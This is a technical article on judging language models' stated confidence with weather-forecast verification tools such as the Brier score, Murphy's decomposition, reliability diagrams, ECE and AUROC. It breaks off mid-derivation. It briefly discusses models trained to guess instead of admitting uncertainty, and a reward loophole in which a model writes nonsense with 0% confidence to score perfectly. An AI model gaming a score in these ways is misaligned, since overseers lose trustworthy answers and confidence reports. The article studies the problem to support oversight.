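# Judging whether language models' stated confidence can be trusted, using methods from weather forecast verification

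## Probability forecasts and a language model's confidence

A probability forecast states as a number how likely an event is, such as a 30% chance of rain tomorrow. The US National Weather Service has included such numbers in its public forecasts since 1965, and forecast verification is the branch of meteorology that compares forecasts with the weather that followed. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now produce such numbers too. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example. Qwen3-14B, a model that anyone can download, was asked to name the first British city to be a European City of Culture. Its final answer was "York, 85", meaning York with 85% confidence, but the correct answer is Glasgow.

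That 85 is a forecast, and the event it forecasts is "this answer is correct". Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, write the relation as

$$v \approx \Pr(y = 1 \mid x, c),$$

where $x$ is the question, $c$ the model's answer, $v$ its confidence, and $y$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Put "rain" for $y = 1$ and this is a rain forecast. Climatology has a counterpart too. Meteorologists use the word for the long-run frequency of an event at a given place and season, which is what a forecaster falls back on when nothing is known about tomorrow in particular. For a language model the counterpart is the base rate, the share of its answers in a set that are correct. If a model gets 70 of 100 questions right, someone who knew only that should put 70% on each answer.

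Tomorrow's rain has not happened yet, whereas a language model's answer is already right or wrong when the model writes it. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) notes in a footnote that a predictor with limited information can be unsure about a settled fact. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, so about 85 in 100 of the answers given 85% confidence should be correct.

Researchers get such a number from a model in four main ways. Stated confidence, which papers call verbalized confidence, is a probability or phrase of certainty that the model writes, like the 85 for York. Token-level confidence is a number that researchers compute from the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens (words or pieces of words) of its answer or of a true/false check on it. Sampling agreement is the share of repeated answers to one question that agree in meaning. A probe is a small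 classifier trained to estimate the chance of a correct answer from the model's hidden states, the internal values it computes while producing its output. All four can serve as forecasts of the same event, so the same checks apply, but their values can differ. For the York answer, the stated confidence was 85, while the probe of Xi and colleagues gave 66.5%.

### The Finley affair

The obvious way to check a forecaster is to count how often the forecasts came true. Sergeant J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps did this in 1884 for an experimental series of tornado forecasts, which covered 18 districts of the central and eastern United States from March to May, and reported that more than 95% were correct. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pools the results:

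| | Tornado observed | No tornado observed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado forecast | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| No tornado forecast | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right 2,708 times out of 2,803, or 96.6%. Two months later, G. K. Gilbert pointed out in the same journal that forecasting "no tornado" on all 2,803 occasions would have been right 98.2% of the time.

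Finley's warnings carried a good deal of information, since a tornado followed 28% of them and under 1% of the all-clears. The forecasts were still worse than useless by percent correct, Finley's own measure, because the 2,680 easy cases dominate the score. Gilbert proposed a replacement that subtracts the hits a random forecaster would get, and the philosopher C. S. Peirce and the mathematician M. H. Doolittle soon proposed different ones. On these three measures, each with a maximum of 1, Finley's forecasts score 0.216, 0.523 and 0.142 respectively.

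When a language model is good at its task, its errors are rare events, as tornadoes are in weather forecasting. In the study by Meyer and colleagues, the model DeepSeek Flash answered 90 of 99 trivia questions correctly. A reviewer who marked every answer correct without reading it would be right 90.9% of the time but would miss all nine errors, the only cases where a review could have helped. Percent correct also works only on yes-or-no forecasts, so applying it to confidence requires a cut-off. If the cut-off is 50%, a confidence of 55% counts the same as one of 99%.

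### Brier's score

Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau was worried about what scoring did to the forecasters. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, observed that it is often easier to work out which forecast would score well than to analyse the weather. A forecaster who gives in to this will "hedge", that is, forecast something other than what he thinks will occur. Brier's criterion was that a verification scheme "should influence the forecaster in no undesirable way". He thought it difficult and perhaps impossible to satisfy in general, but saw one situation where it seemed within reach, namely when forecasters state probabilities. (He had been at this for some years. A Weather Bureau paper of his from 1944 has "Verification of a Forecaster's Confidence" in its title.)

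Much the same complaint applies to language models. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual tests reward guessing over admitting uncertainty, and that optimizing models for these tests trains them to guess.

Brier's remedy, in the form now usual for yes/no events, is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome:

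$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(v_i - y_i)^2 .$$

Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and lower is better. For a single answer at 85% confidence:

- wrong, as with York: $(0.85 - 0)^2 = 0.7225$
- right: $(0.85 - 1)^2 = 0.0225$

One wrong answer at 85% confidence therefore adds about as much to the score as 32 right ones at 85%. Brier's original formula adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives exactly twice the modern value. The difference matters only when reading his 1950 paper, whose figures are halved below.

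Brier's example has ten actual rain forecasts, which score 0.095. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who could not tell the occasions apart would have done best to say 30% every time, for a score of 0.21. In general, always stating the base rate $b$ gives an expected score of $b(1-b)$, which *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) also uses as its benchmark for forecasters with no skill.

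On this score, where lower is better, Finley's forecasts get 0.034 if they are read as probabilities of 0 and 1. Never forecasting a tornado gets 0.0182, and stating the climatological 1.8% every time gets 0.0179. If Finley had said 28% where he said "tornado" and 0.85% where he said "no tornado", he would have scored 0.0153 and beaten both, with the same maps and the same judgement about which districts were in danger. He did worse than both because he had to say yes or no. The two percentages come from the outcomes, so he could not have known them in advance, but a forecaster with a few seasons of records could have come close.

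A Brier score is also hard to interpret without the base rate, which here is the share of answers that are correct. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 four-choice questions to 15 commercial models and asked for a probability with each answer. Someone who picks at random and always says 25% can expect to score 0.1875, and five of the models did worse than that. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103 and a human volunteer 0.105, but the model got 82.7% of the questions right and the volunteer 70.5%. If each had given their own base rate as the probability for every answer, they would have scored about 0.143 and 0.208. The volunteer's stated confidence halved the error of that flat forecast and the model's cut it by a little over a quarter, so the model's good score owed more to how often it was right.

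A forecaster who always states the base rate can match the observed frequency without helping to tell which outcomes are more likely. *Pitfalls* gives the example of assigning each of 100 cardinals a 1% chance of becoming pope. One of them does, so the forecasts match the frequency exactly, but they don't help anyone predict which cardinal it will be. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compares the stated confidence of five small models to such a forecaster, who always predicts the historical average. Distinguishing this failing from inaccurate probabilities requires splitting the Brier score into three terms.

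### Why the squared error and not some other

Suppose the true probability that an answer is correct is $p$, and the forecaster states $q$. With probability $p$ the penalty is $(1-q)^2$, and otherwise it is $q^2$. The expected penalty is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The last term does not contain $q$, so the forecaster cannot change it. The term before it is zero when $q = p$ and positive otherwise, so only stating the true probability minimizes the average penalty. With $p = 0.7$, the average penalty is 0.21 for a forecast of 70%, 0.25 for 90%, and 0.30 for 100%.

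A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster minimizes the expected penalty by stating the true probability. It is strictly proper if every other forecast has a higher expected penalty, as with the Brier score. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit John McCarthy with the first clear statement of the idea in 1956.

Many reasonable-looking rules fail the test. One is the absolute difference between $q$ and the outcome. With $p = 0.7$, an honest forecast of 70% gets an average penalty of 0.42, while a forecast of 100% gets only 0.30. The teaching note *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) has its readers show that the absolute difference always favours rounding to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. Dropping the square therefore rewards the rounding that Brier wanted to eliminate.

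*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives the usual explanation of proper rules, that they encourage forecasters to be careful and honest. This applies to a meteorologist who sees the monthly scores, but it applies to a language model only if its developers use the score in training, as Damani and colleagues did. Scoring a finished model does not change it, but with a proper rule the evaluator can still be sure that no systematic distortion of the true probabilities can lower the expected score.

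### Where the correspondence is imperfect

A weather forecaster cannot make it rain. A language model writes the answer as well as the forecast of its correctness, and this opens a loophole that meteorology never had to close: write nonsense, state 0% confidence, and collect a perfect Brier score. Damani and colleagues had to face this because they trained a model on a reward of 1 for a correct answer (0 for a wrong one) minus the squared error of its confidence. Their proof that the loophole stays shut is short. For an answer with probability $p$ of being correct and an honestly stated confidence, the expected reward is

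$$p - p(1-p) = p^2,$$

which rises with $p$, so the model does best to give the answer most likely to be right. The result depends on the choice of rule. Put the logarithmic score in place of the squared error (the penalty is then minus the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, and this rule too is strictly proper). Sure nonsense at 0% still earns 0. An honest fifty-fifty answer earns $0.5 - 0.69 = -0.19$, so the nonsense wins.

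A proper scoring rule gives a model an incentive to report its confidence honestly once its answer is fixed, but doesn't govern which answer it gives. A language model's Brier score therefore needs to be reported with its accuracy. Two models given the same questions are also forecasting different events, because each forecasts whether its own answer is correct. Ranking them by raw Brier score is like ranking forecasters in two cities with different climates, since the score depends on how often each model is right as well as on its skill at judging its answers.

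A person or a program has to judge whether a language model's answer is correct, whereas a gauge can settle whether it rained. The National Weather Service's *Product Guide* defines a chance of rain as the chance of at least 0.01 inch of precipitation at a given point in a specified period. Grading an answer may mean deciding whether "Hazell" is acceptable for "James Hazell", and the automatic matching that Meyer and colleagues started from marked it wrong. Weather observations also contain errors. Finley admitted that more than 800 reporting stations were too few to cover the districts, so some of the "false alarms" in the table may have been tornadoes that nobody reported. The meteorologists' online guide *Forecast verification* says that verifiers mostly ignore such errors, and treats this as acceptable when the errors are much smaller than those of the forecasts. Before ignoring grading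 errors, one has to check that they are similarly small compared with the errors in the model's stated confidence.

For oversight, the most important difference between weather forecasts and a language model's stated confidence is that many of the model's answers are never graded. Checking a rain forecast takes little more than a rain gauge, but grading an answer takes someone's time or a reference answer prepared in advance. The graded answers are therefore only a sample, often drawn from test questions. An overseer who wants to use confidence to decide which answers can skip review needs to know whether it is reliable for the answers that nobody will grade.

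## Splitting the Brier score into reliability, resolution and uncertainty

Suppose three language models answer the same 100 questions and give the same answers, 60 of them correct. The models differ only in the confidence they state:

| | Confidence on 50 answers, 45 of them correct | Confidence on the other 50, 15 of them correct |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Model B | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Model C | 1.0 | 0.8 |

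Model A states the base rate as its confidence in every answer. Model B states higher confidence in the half of its answers that is more often correct, and its confidence in each half matches the share that is correct. Model C separates the same two halves, but its confidence is too high in both, slightly in the stronger half and far more in the weaker one.

The Brier scores are 0.24 for A, 0.15 for B and 0.28 for C. Lower is better, so C ranks last, behind even A, whose confidence gives no clue as to which answers to check. Yet anyone who had learned how often C is right at each of its two confidence levels could use them exactly as they would use B's. The total score doesn't show this. In 1973, the meteorologist Allan Murphy published the standard method for splitting the score into its components.

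### Murphy's identity

Sort the $N$ answers by stated confidence, so that all answers with the same confidence form one level. For level $k$:

- $c_k$ is the confidence stated at that level
- $w_k$ is the share of all answers that fall in it
- $a_k$ is the share of its answers that are correct

Write $a$ for the base rate, called $b$ earlier.

Within level $k$, a share $a_k$ of the answers is correct and costs $(1-c_k)^2$ each, while the rest cost $c_k^2$ each. The average cost is

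$$a_k(1-c_k)^2 + (1-a_k)c_k^2 = (c_k-a_k)^2 + a_k(1-a_k).$$

This is the algebra that showed the Brier score to be proper, with the observed accuracy $a_k$ in place of the true probability. Averaging over the levels gives

$$\text{Brier} = \sum_k w_k(c_k-a_k)^2 + \sum_k w_k\,a_k(1-a_k).$$

The meteorologist Frederick Sanders published this two-term split in 1963. The sum on the left is the reliability term, which is zero when every stated probability equals the observed frequency. The sum on the right measures how mixed the outcomes remain within each level, and it is zero only if every level is all correct or all wrong. Sanders called it "resolution" although lower values are better, which can confuse readers of the older papers. The forecaster controls the right-hand term by deciding which occasions share a level, although the psychologist Yates (1982) observed in *External Correspondence*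 that the forecaster seems at first to have no control over it, because the formula contains only outcomes.

The drawback of Sanders's split is that this sum also depends on how hard the cases are. If a model gets 99% of its answers right, the sum can't exceed 0.0099, even if the confidence is worthless. Murphy separated the two influences. Because the weighted average of the $a_k$ is $a$,

$$\sum_k w_k\,a_k(1-a_k) = a - \sum_k w_k a_k^2 \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_k w_k(a_k-a)^2 = \sum_k w_k a_k^2 - a^2 .$$

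Adding the two equations leaves $a - a^2 = a(1-a)$ on the right. Sanders's sum is therefore $a(1-a)$ minus the spread of the $a_k$ around $a$, and

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k w_k(c_k-a_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum_k w_k(a_k-a)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{a(1-a)}_{\text{uncertainty}} .$$

Statisticians call this step the law of total variance, and *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification* (Hebling Vieira, 2026) derives it that way in two lines. Murphy's derivation was longer and used quadratic equations and geometrical arguments.

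For Model C, with half of the answers at each level:

- reliability: $0.5(1.0-0.9)^2 + 0.5(0.8-0.3)^2 = 0.005 + 0.125 = 0.13$
- resolution: $0.5(0.9-0.6)^2 + 0.5(0.3-0.6)^2 = 0.045 + 0.045 = 0.09$
- uncertainty: $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$

The Brier score is then $0.13 - 0.09 + 0.24 = 0.28$. Averaging the squared errors of the individual answers gives the same score. Five wrong answers at 1.0 add 1 each, 15 right ones at 0.8 add 0.04 each, and 35 wrong ones at 0.8 add 0.64 each, which makes 28 over 100 answers, or 0.28.

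| | Reliability (lower is better) | Resolution (higher is better) | Uncertainty | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Model B | 0 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Model C | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.28 |

A and B are both perfectly reliable, so both would pass a test of calibration alone. But A always states the base rate, and *On Comparing Probability Forecasters* (DeGroot and Fienberg, 1983) calls such a forecaster "clearly useless" to anyone who already knows that rate.

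The resolution term does not contain $c_k$, so it depends only on how the model groups its answers, and the stated numbers serve as labels for the groups. Yates gives a deliberately absurd example in which an analyst forecasts an even multiple of 10% (0%, 20% and so on) on every day when the stock market goes on to rise, and an odd multiple (10%, 30% and so on) on every other day. These forecasts have perfect resolution, but a reader would have to notice the pattern to use them. Resolution also differs from sharpness, which is the meteorologists' term for how widely the stated numbers are spread. A model that tossed a coin to choose between 1% and 99% would be very sharp but have an expected resolution close to zero.

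The uncertainty term is the score of always stating the base rate. It is largest, at 0.25, when half of the answers are correct, and falls to zero when all are correct or all are wrong. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert remark that it has "nothing to do with forecast quality". Ignoring it can make the worse of two forecasters look better. In another of Yates's examples, one diagnostician has a better (lower) score than another, 0.13 against 0.23, but 10% of the first one's patients have the disease and 45% of the second one's do. Always stating those base rates would have scored 0.09 and about 0.25, so the first diagnostician did worse than that and the second did better.

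For a language model, the uncertainty term depends on accuracy, and a low value does not mean the model performs well. Xi and colleagues found an uncertainty of 0.194 for the stated confidence of Qwen3-14B on the trivia set TriviaQA, where it got 73% right, and 0.067 on the harder set SimpleQA, where it got under 7% right. Whether an answer is right is easier to forecast on SimpleQA only because the model is nearly always wrong.

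### Reading a reliability diagram

Meteorologists usually inspect the terms on a graph. The Met Office's *Reliability and sharpness diagrams* describes a graph with stated probability on the horizontal axis, observed frequency on the vertical axis, and one point for each probability level. Reliable forecasts lie on the diagonal. For a language model, a point below the diagonal means overconfidence and a point above it means underconfidence.

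Model A has a single point on the diagonal, at (0.6, 0.6). Model B has two points on the diagonal, at (0.9, 0.9) and (0.3, 0.3). Model C's points have the same heights as B's but lie further right, at (1.0, 0.9) and (0.8, 0.3).

A horizontal line at the base rate, 0.6, lets the diagram show resolution as well as reliability. The reliability term is the weighted average of the squared vertical distances from the points to the diagonal, and the resolution term is the same average for the distances to the horizontal line. A good model's points are therefore close to the diagonal and far from the horizontal line. Looking only at the diagonal is an easy mistake, and it makes Model A seem flawless.

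Some diagrams also include a line halfway between the diagonal and the base-rate line, which DKRZ's *RelDiag*, a guide to plotting software from the German Climate Computing Centre, calls the "no skill" line. A point nearer to the diagonal than to the base-rate line improves on the flat forecast, and a point nearer to the base-rate line does worse. C's point at 1.0 is 0.1 from the diagonal and 0.3 from the base-rate line, and it lowers the Brier score by 0.04 relative to Model A. C's claims of certainty are wrong one time in ten, but they still score better than stating 60% would. Its point at 0.8 is 0.5 from the diagonal and 0.3 from the base-rate line, and it raises the score by 0.08, so C scores worse than A entirely because of its answers at 80%.

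Real diagrams are untidier. Kolassa, in *The Brier score and its decomposition*, works through 64 forecasts at five levels:

| Stated probability | Number of forecasts | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 16 | 0.19 |
| 0.50 | 20 | 0.45 |
| 0.75 | 12 | 0.75 |
| 1.00 | 8 | 0.875 |

The forecasts are well calibrated in the middle of the curve and overconfident at the ends. The reliability term is small, 0.012, and the eight forecasts of 0% account for about two thirds of it. Events given a 0% chance also happened more often than those given 25%, but with only eight cases at 0%, this may be luck. A diagram should therefore show the number of cases behind each point. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, propose drawing the diagram with isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that never falls and merges neighbouring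 levels that are out of order. In Kolassa's table, it would combine the two lowest levels into one with 5 events in 24 forecasts, or 21%. The analyst also doesn't have to choose how to group the forecasts, which can change the terms considerably.

Perfect resolution would put every point at the very top or bottom of the diagram, which is unrealistic to expect. Yates reproduces the diagram of a Chicago forecaster who predicted rain or snow twelve hours ahead and came much closer to perfect calibration than to perfect resolution.

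### Recalibration and its limit

Recalibration replaces each stated probability with the accuracy observed at that level on graded examples. Model C's 1.0 becomes 0.9 and its 0.8 becomes 0.3, which makes Model C identical to Model B. On the diagram, the points move horizontally onto the diagonal, so the reliability term falls to zero. The resolution term stays the same because the points keep their heights, and therefore their distances from the base-rate line.

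Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, defines the terms using the Brier scores of the forecasts as issued, the recalibrated forecasts and the flat forecast. For Model C, these scores are 0.28, 0.15 and 0.24.

- Reliability is what recalibration gains: $0.28 - 0.15 = 0.13$.
- Resolution is the recalibrated forecast's gain over the flat one: $0.24 - 0.15 = 0.09$.
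- Uncertainty is the score of the flat forecast: $0.24$.

The reliability term is thus a loss that someone with enough graded answers can recover. How much this is worth varies a great deal between real cases. Xi and colleagues split the Brier scores of Qwen3-14B's stated confidence on two sets of factual questions as follows (they grouped the confidences into ten bins, so the terms only roughly add up):

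| | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntityQuestions | 0.297 | 0.040 | 0.207 | 0.455 |
| SimpleQA | 0.480 | 0.001 | 0.067 | 0.532 |

The stated confidence is far too unreliable to take at face value on either dataset. On EntityQuestions, though, it resembles Model C, because recalibration could lower its Brier score to about 0.167 (uncertainty minus resolution), well below the 0.207 of a flat forecast. On SimpleQA, recalibration would give 0.066, compared with 0.067 for a flat forecast, so the result would be essentially a Model A.

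These are best cases, because they assume that the correction is learned from the same answers it corrects. In practice, someone has to learn it from one set of graded answers and apply it to others. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) warns that fitting the correction on the classifier's training data can make the calibration look better than it is.

Recalibration can't help Model A. It replaces each stated confidence with another, and A always states the same one, so both halves would still get the same confidence. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado illustrate the loss with two equally common kinds of case, one where the event has a 90% chance and one where it has a 10% chance. A constant forecast of 50% is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.25. Of that, 0.16 comes from failing to tell the two kinds apart, and adjusting the 50% can't remove it. Removing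 it requires a different signal that retains more of what distinguishes the cases. Xi and colleagues give this as a reason for looking inside the model instead of rescaling its stated confidence.

Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, proved more generally that the recalibrated forecast has the best expected score of any forecast made from the original alone. An overseer who has only C's confidence therefore can't produce a forecast with a better expected score than Model B's.

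A careless correction can also destroy resolution. Replacing both of Model C's confidence values with 0.6 reduces the reliability term to zero, just as replacing them with 0.9 and 0.3 does, but it turns C into Model A, which has no resolution. A developer who targets only calibration has no reason to prefer one correction to the other.

Combining forecasts can instead make reliable forecasts unreliable. DeGroot and Fienberg note that the average of two well-calibrated forecasters need not be well calibrated. Averaging A and B gives 0.75 on the strong half and 0.45 on the weak half, where 90% and 30% of the answers are correct. The resolution is still 0.09, but the averaged forecasts are not extreme enough, so the Brier score rises from B's 0.15 to 0.1725. Recalibration would correct this too.

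The split can also show what a forecaster has learned. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) reports an experiment in which 300 novices judged how likely it was that images of white blood cells showed cancerous cells, before and after seeing an image classifier's predictions. Those who saw the classifier's cautious original probabilities improved their reliability term from 0.063 to 0.041. Their resolution rose by 0.010, but this could not be distinguished from the changes in two other groups whose reliability had not improved. So these novices probably learned mostly to be less certain, and became only a little better at telling cancerous cells from others.

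### The same split for other scores

None of this is peculiar to squared errors. DeGroot and Fienberg had divided every proper score for yes/no events into a calibration part and a part for what they called refinement. Bröcker extended the three-term version to every strictly proper score and to events with more than two outcomes. Let $d(q,p)$ be the extra expected penalty for stating $q$ when the true probability is $p$, and let $e(a)$ be the expected penalty for stating the base rate every time. Then the average score is

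$$\sum_k w_k\,d(c_k,a_k) - \sum_k w_k\,d(a,a_k) + e(a),$$

with reliability, resolution and uncertainty in the same order as before. For the Brier score $d(q,p)$ is $(q-p)^2$ and $e(a)$ is $a(1-a)$, which gives Murphy's identity back.

The size of the terms depends on the score. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023), which calls them miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty, applies several scores to one set of solar flare forecasts. The uncertainty term is 0.211 under the Brier score and 0.614 under the logarithmic score. Under the logarithmic score, Models B and C both have a resolution of 0.205 and an uncertainty of 0.673. B's reliability term is still zero, but C's is infinite because C stated certainty on five wrong answers. That gave the actual outcomes a probability of zero, and the logarithm of zero has no finite value.

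The choice of score can therefore make an unreliable model look somewhat bad or infinitely bad. Bröcker notes that no general rule determines how a score will rank unreliable forecasts, even when one contains all the information in the other. For example, C's numbers contain more information than A's, since anyone who has them can ignore them and say 0.6, but nobody can work out C's numbers from A's. C still has the worse Brier score. When both forecasters are calibrated, the one that can imitate the other without being imitated in return scores better under every strictly proper score. B can imitate A in this way, so B scores better, and DeGroot and Fienberg call B more refined. They also show that many pairs of calibrated forecasters can't be ordered this way, because neither can imitate the other.

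### ECE, AUROC and the skill score

Papers on language models seldom print Murphy's three terms. They more often report expected calibration error (ECE) and AUROC, and forecasters add the skill score. For the three models the values are:

| | ECE (lower is better) | AUROC (higher is better) | Skill score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Model B | 0 | 0.8125 | 0.375 |
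| Model C | 0.30 | 0.8125 | −0.17 |

ECE is the average gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_k w_k\,|c_k - a_k| .$$

It is the reliability term with absolute values in place of squares. For Model C it is $0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.30$. It has no counterpart to the resolution term, so Models A and B both score zero.

The omission matters in practice. Ghosh and colleagues compared three kinds of confidence on 842 questions, of which the models had answered 28% correctly:

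| | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.033 | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.034 | 0.002 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Sampling agreement | 0.068 | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Ranking the three methods by ECE exactly reverses their ranking by Brier score. Stated confidence has the lowest ECE because, once recalibrated, it stays near the base rate. In nine of the ten combinations of model and question set, it never rose above 50%. Sampling agreement has twice the ECE but also twice the resolution, and its gain in resolution is about five times its loss in reliability. Choosing by ECE would therefore have selected stated confidence, the least informative of the three. Yates complained in 1982 that research on human judgement focused on calibration, perhaps to the neglect of more important qualities, and the popularity of ECE suggests that research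 on language models does the same.

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Model B's 60 correct and 40 wrong answers form 2,400 pairs. The correct answer has the higher confidence in $45 \times 35 = 1{,}575$ of them, and the two are tied in 750, so AUROC is $(1{,}575 + 375)/2{,}400 = 0.8125$. Model C gets the same result because AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences. A recalibration that keeps this order therefore leaves AUROC unchanged, unless it changes which answers are tied.

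*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) judges AUROC less useful for deployment than calibration measures because it does not show whether stated confidence matches accuracy. That is fair if people will take the stated confidence at face value. An overseer who can recalibrate using graded answers should instead consider AUROC more useful, because recalibration can correct a bad scale but mostly can't correct a bad ordering. Reporting both is sensible, and *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) does so for the reason Model A illustrates.

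AUROC does detect one fault that the resolution term misses, a reversed ranking. Suppose Model B swapped its labels, stating 0.3 on the strong half and 0.9 on the weak half. The resolution would still be 0.09, because the groups are the same, but AUROC would fall to 0.1875, far below the chance level of 0.5. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) describes the extreme case, a classifier that is always exactly wrong yet has the highest possible resolution. Its error shows up in the reliability term, which reaches its maximum of 1. Replacing each stated confidence with the accuracy observed at that level would correct even this classifier, but a recalibration method that preserves order would not.

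The skill score compares the Brier score with that of the flat forecast:

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{Brier}}{a(1-a)} = \frac{\text{resolution} - \text{reliability}}{\text{uncertainty}} .$$

The Brier skill score is 1 for perfect forecasts, 0 for a forecast that always gives the average accuracy, and negative for anything worse. Dividing by the uncertainty makes it fairer than the raw Brier score for comparing models of different accuracy, but it combines resolution and reliability into one number and so doesn't show either separately. For example, a simple correction would raise C's score from −0.17 to 0.375, but the score alone doesn't show this. A score of zero can mean that the confidence contains no information, as with A, or that it contains a good deal of information but miscalibration cancels the benefit.

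The result also depends on what counts as the flat forecast. Siegert argues that the long-run average is often too easy to beat, and that forecasts should be compared with whatever one would use without them. Using a relative of the Brier score for temperatures, he measured the resolution of forecasts of European summer temperature, which has been rising. It was 0.079 kelvin against the long-run average and 0.043 against a forecast based on the previous summer. Similarly, if an overseer already knows how accurate a model is on each kind of question, the model's stated confidence has to improve on those accuracy rates, which are a stronger baseline than the overall base rate.

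Two models can match on all three terms and still differ in how many answers an overseer can accept. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* points out that two sets of judgements with the same resolution can support opposite decisions. Suppose a calibrated model gives 1.0 confidence to 36 answers, all of them correct, and 0.375 to the other 64, of which 24 are correct. Its accuracy, reliability, resolution and Brier score are all identical to Model B's. An overseer who accepts only answers with at least a 95% chance of being right can take 36 answers from this model and none from B. If the threshold is 90%, the overseer can take 50 from B and still only 36 from the other model.

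## Estimating the three terms from a limited set of graded answers

Model B got 45 right out of the 50 answers to which it gave 90% confidence. The 95% confidence interval for its long-run accuracy at that level is about 79% to 96%. An overseer who plans to rely on the model for thousands of further answers needs the long-run accuracy, but a few hundred graded answers give only an estimate of it. Estimates of the reliability and resolution terms are also noisy, and the usual formulas tend to make a model look less reliable than it is.

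### What binning does to the identity

Murphy's identity is exact when all the answers at a level have the same confidence. Token-level confidence hardly ever takes the same value twice, so analysts sort it into bins, such as 0.8 to 1.0, and use each bin's average confidence as $c_k$. The three terms then no longer add up to the Brier score. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe (2008), in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, supply the missing part:

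$$\text{Brier} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k\sum_{i \in k}(v_i-c_k)^2}_{\text{within-bin variance}} - \underbrace{\frac{2}{N}\sum_k\sum_{i \in k}(v_i-c_k)(y_i-a_k)}_{\text{within-bin covariance}} .$$

Suppose an analyst puts both of Model C's confidence levels, 1.0 and 0.8, into one bin. The average confidence is 0.9 and the accuracy is 0.6, so reliability is 0.09, resolution is 0 and uncertainty is 0.24. These three terms combine to 0.33, but C's Brier score is 0.28. The difference comes from variation within the bin. The variance term is 0.01, because every confidence lies 0.1 from the bin's average. The covariance term is positive, at 0.06, because the higher confidence goes with the higher accuracy. Adding the variance term and subtracting the covariance term gives the Brier score, $0.33 + 0.01 - 0.06 = 0.28$.

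Stephenson and colleagues add the two extra terms to resolution, which raises it from 0 to 0.05. Siegert's score differences include them in reliability instead, which lowers it from 0.09 to 0.04. Without bins, C's reliability was 0.13 and its resolution was 0.09, so neither convention recovers the unbinned values. Stephenson and colleagues' example used 4,928 forecasts of whether the equatorial Pacific would be warmer than normal. With only a few bins, the three terms combined exceeded the Brier score by up to 25%.

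The position of the bin edges matters too. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021), in *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, plot 92 rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 bins and get three very different diagrams. Bins with equal numbers of forecasts are often no better, because repeated values fall on the edges. Language models repeat values often. If a model's most common stated confidence is 90% and a bin edge lies at 0.9, the software's rule for edge values determines whether the largest group of answers goes in the bin below 0.9 or the one above.

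An easy solution for stated confidence is to treat each distinct number as its own level, since models use few of them. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) asked six recent models for a number from 0 to 100 and found that they used only 15 to 28 different values. In *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (2026), two models that rated their own translations used only multiples of 0.1. But the answers are spread very unevenly over these levels. In *Rescaling confidence*, Gemini 3.1 Pro said exactly 100 on 68.4% of the items. At that rate, a set of 200 graded answers would leave about 63 for all its other values combined.

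*Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) averages over the digits the model might have written, weighted by their token probabilities, instead of using the written number. This raises the number of distinct values from at most 12 to at least 630, which brings back the binning problem.

### Why a perfect model looks slightly unreliable

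Take a model that is perfectly calibrated in the long run, and let $p_k$ be its true accuracy at level $k$. Among $n_k$ graded answers, the observed accuracy $a_k$ misses $p_k$ by chance, and the squared miss averages $p_k(1-p_k)/n_k$. The reliability term weights each level by $n_k/N$, so $n_k$ cancels and the expected reliability term is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_k p_k(1-p_k).$$

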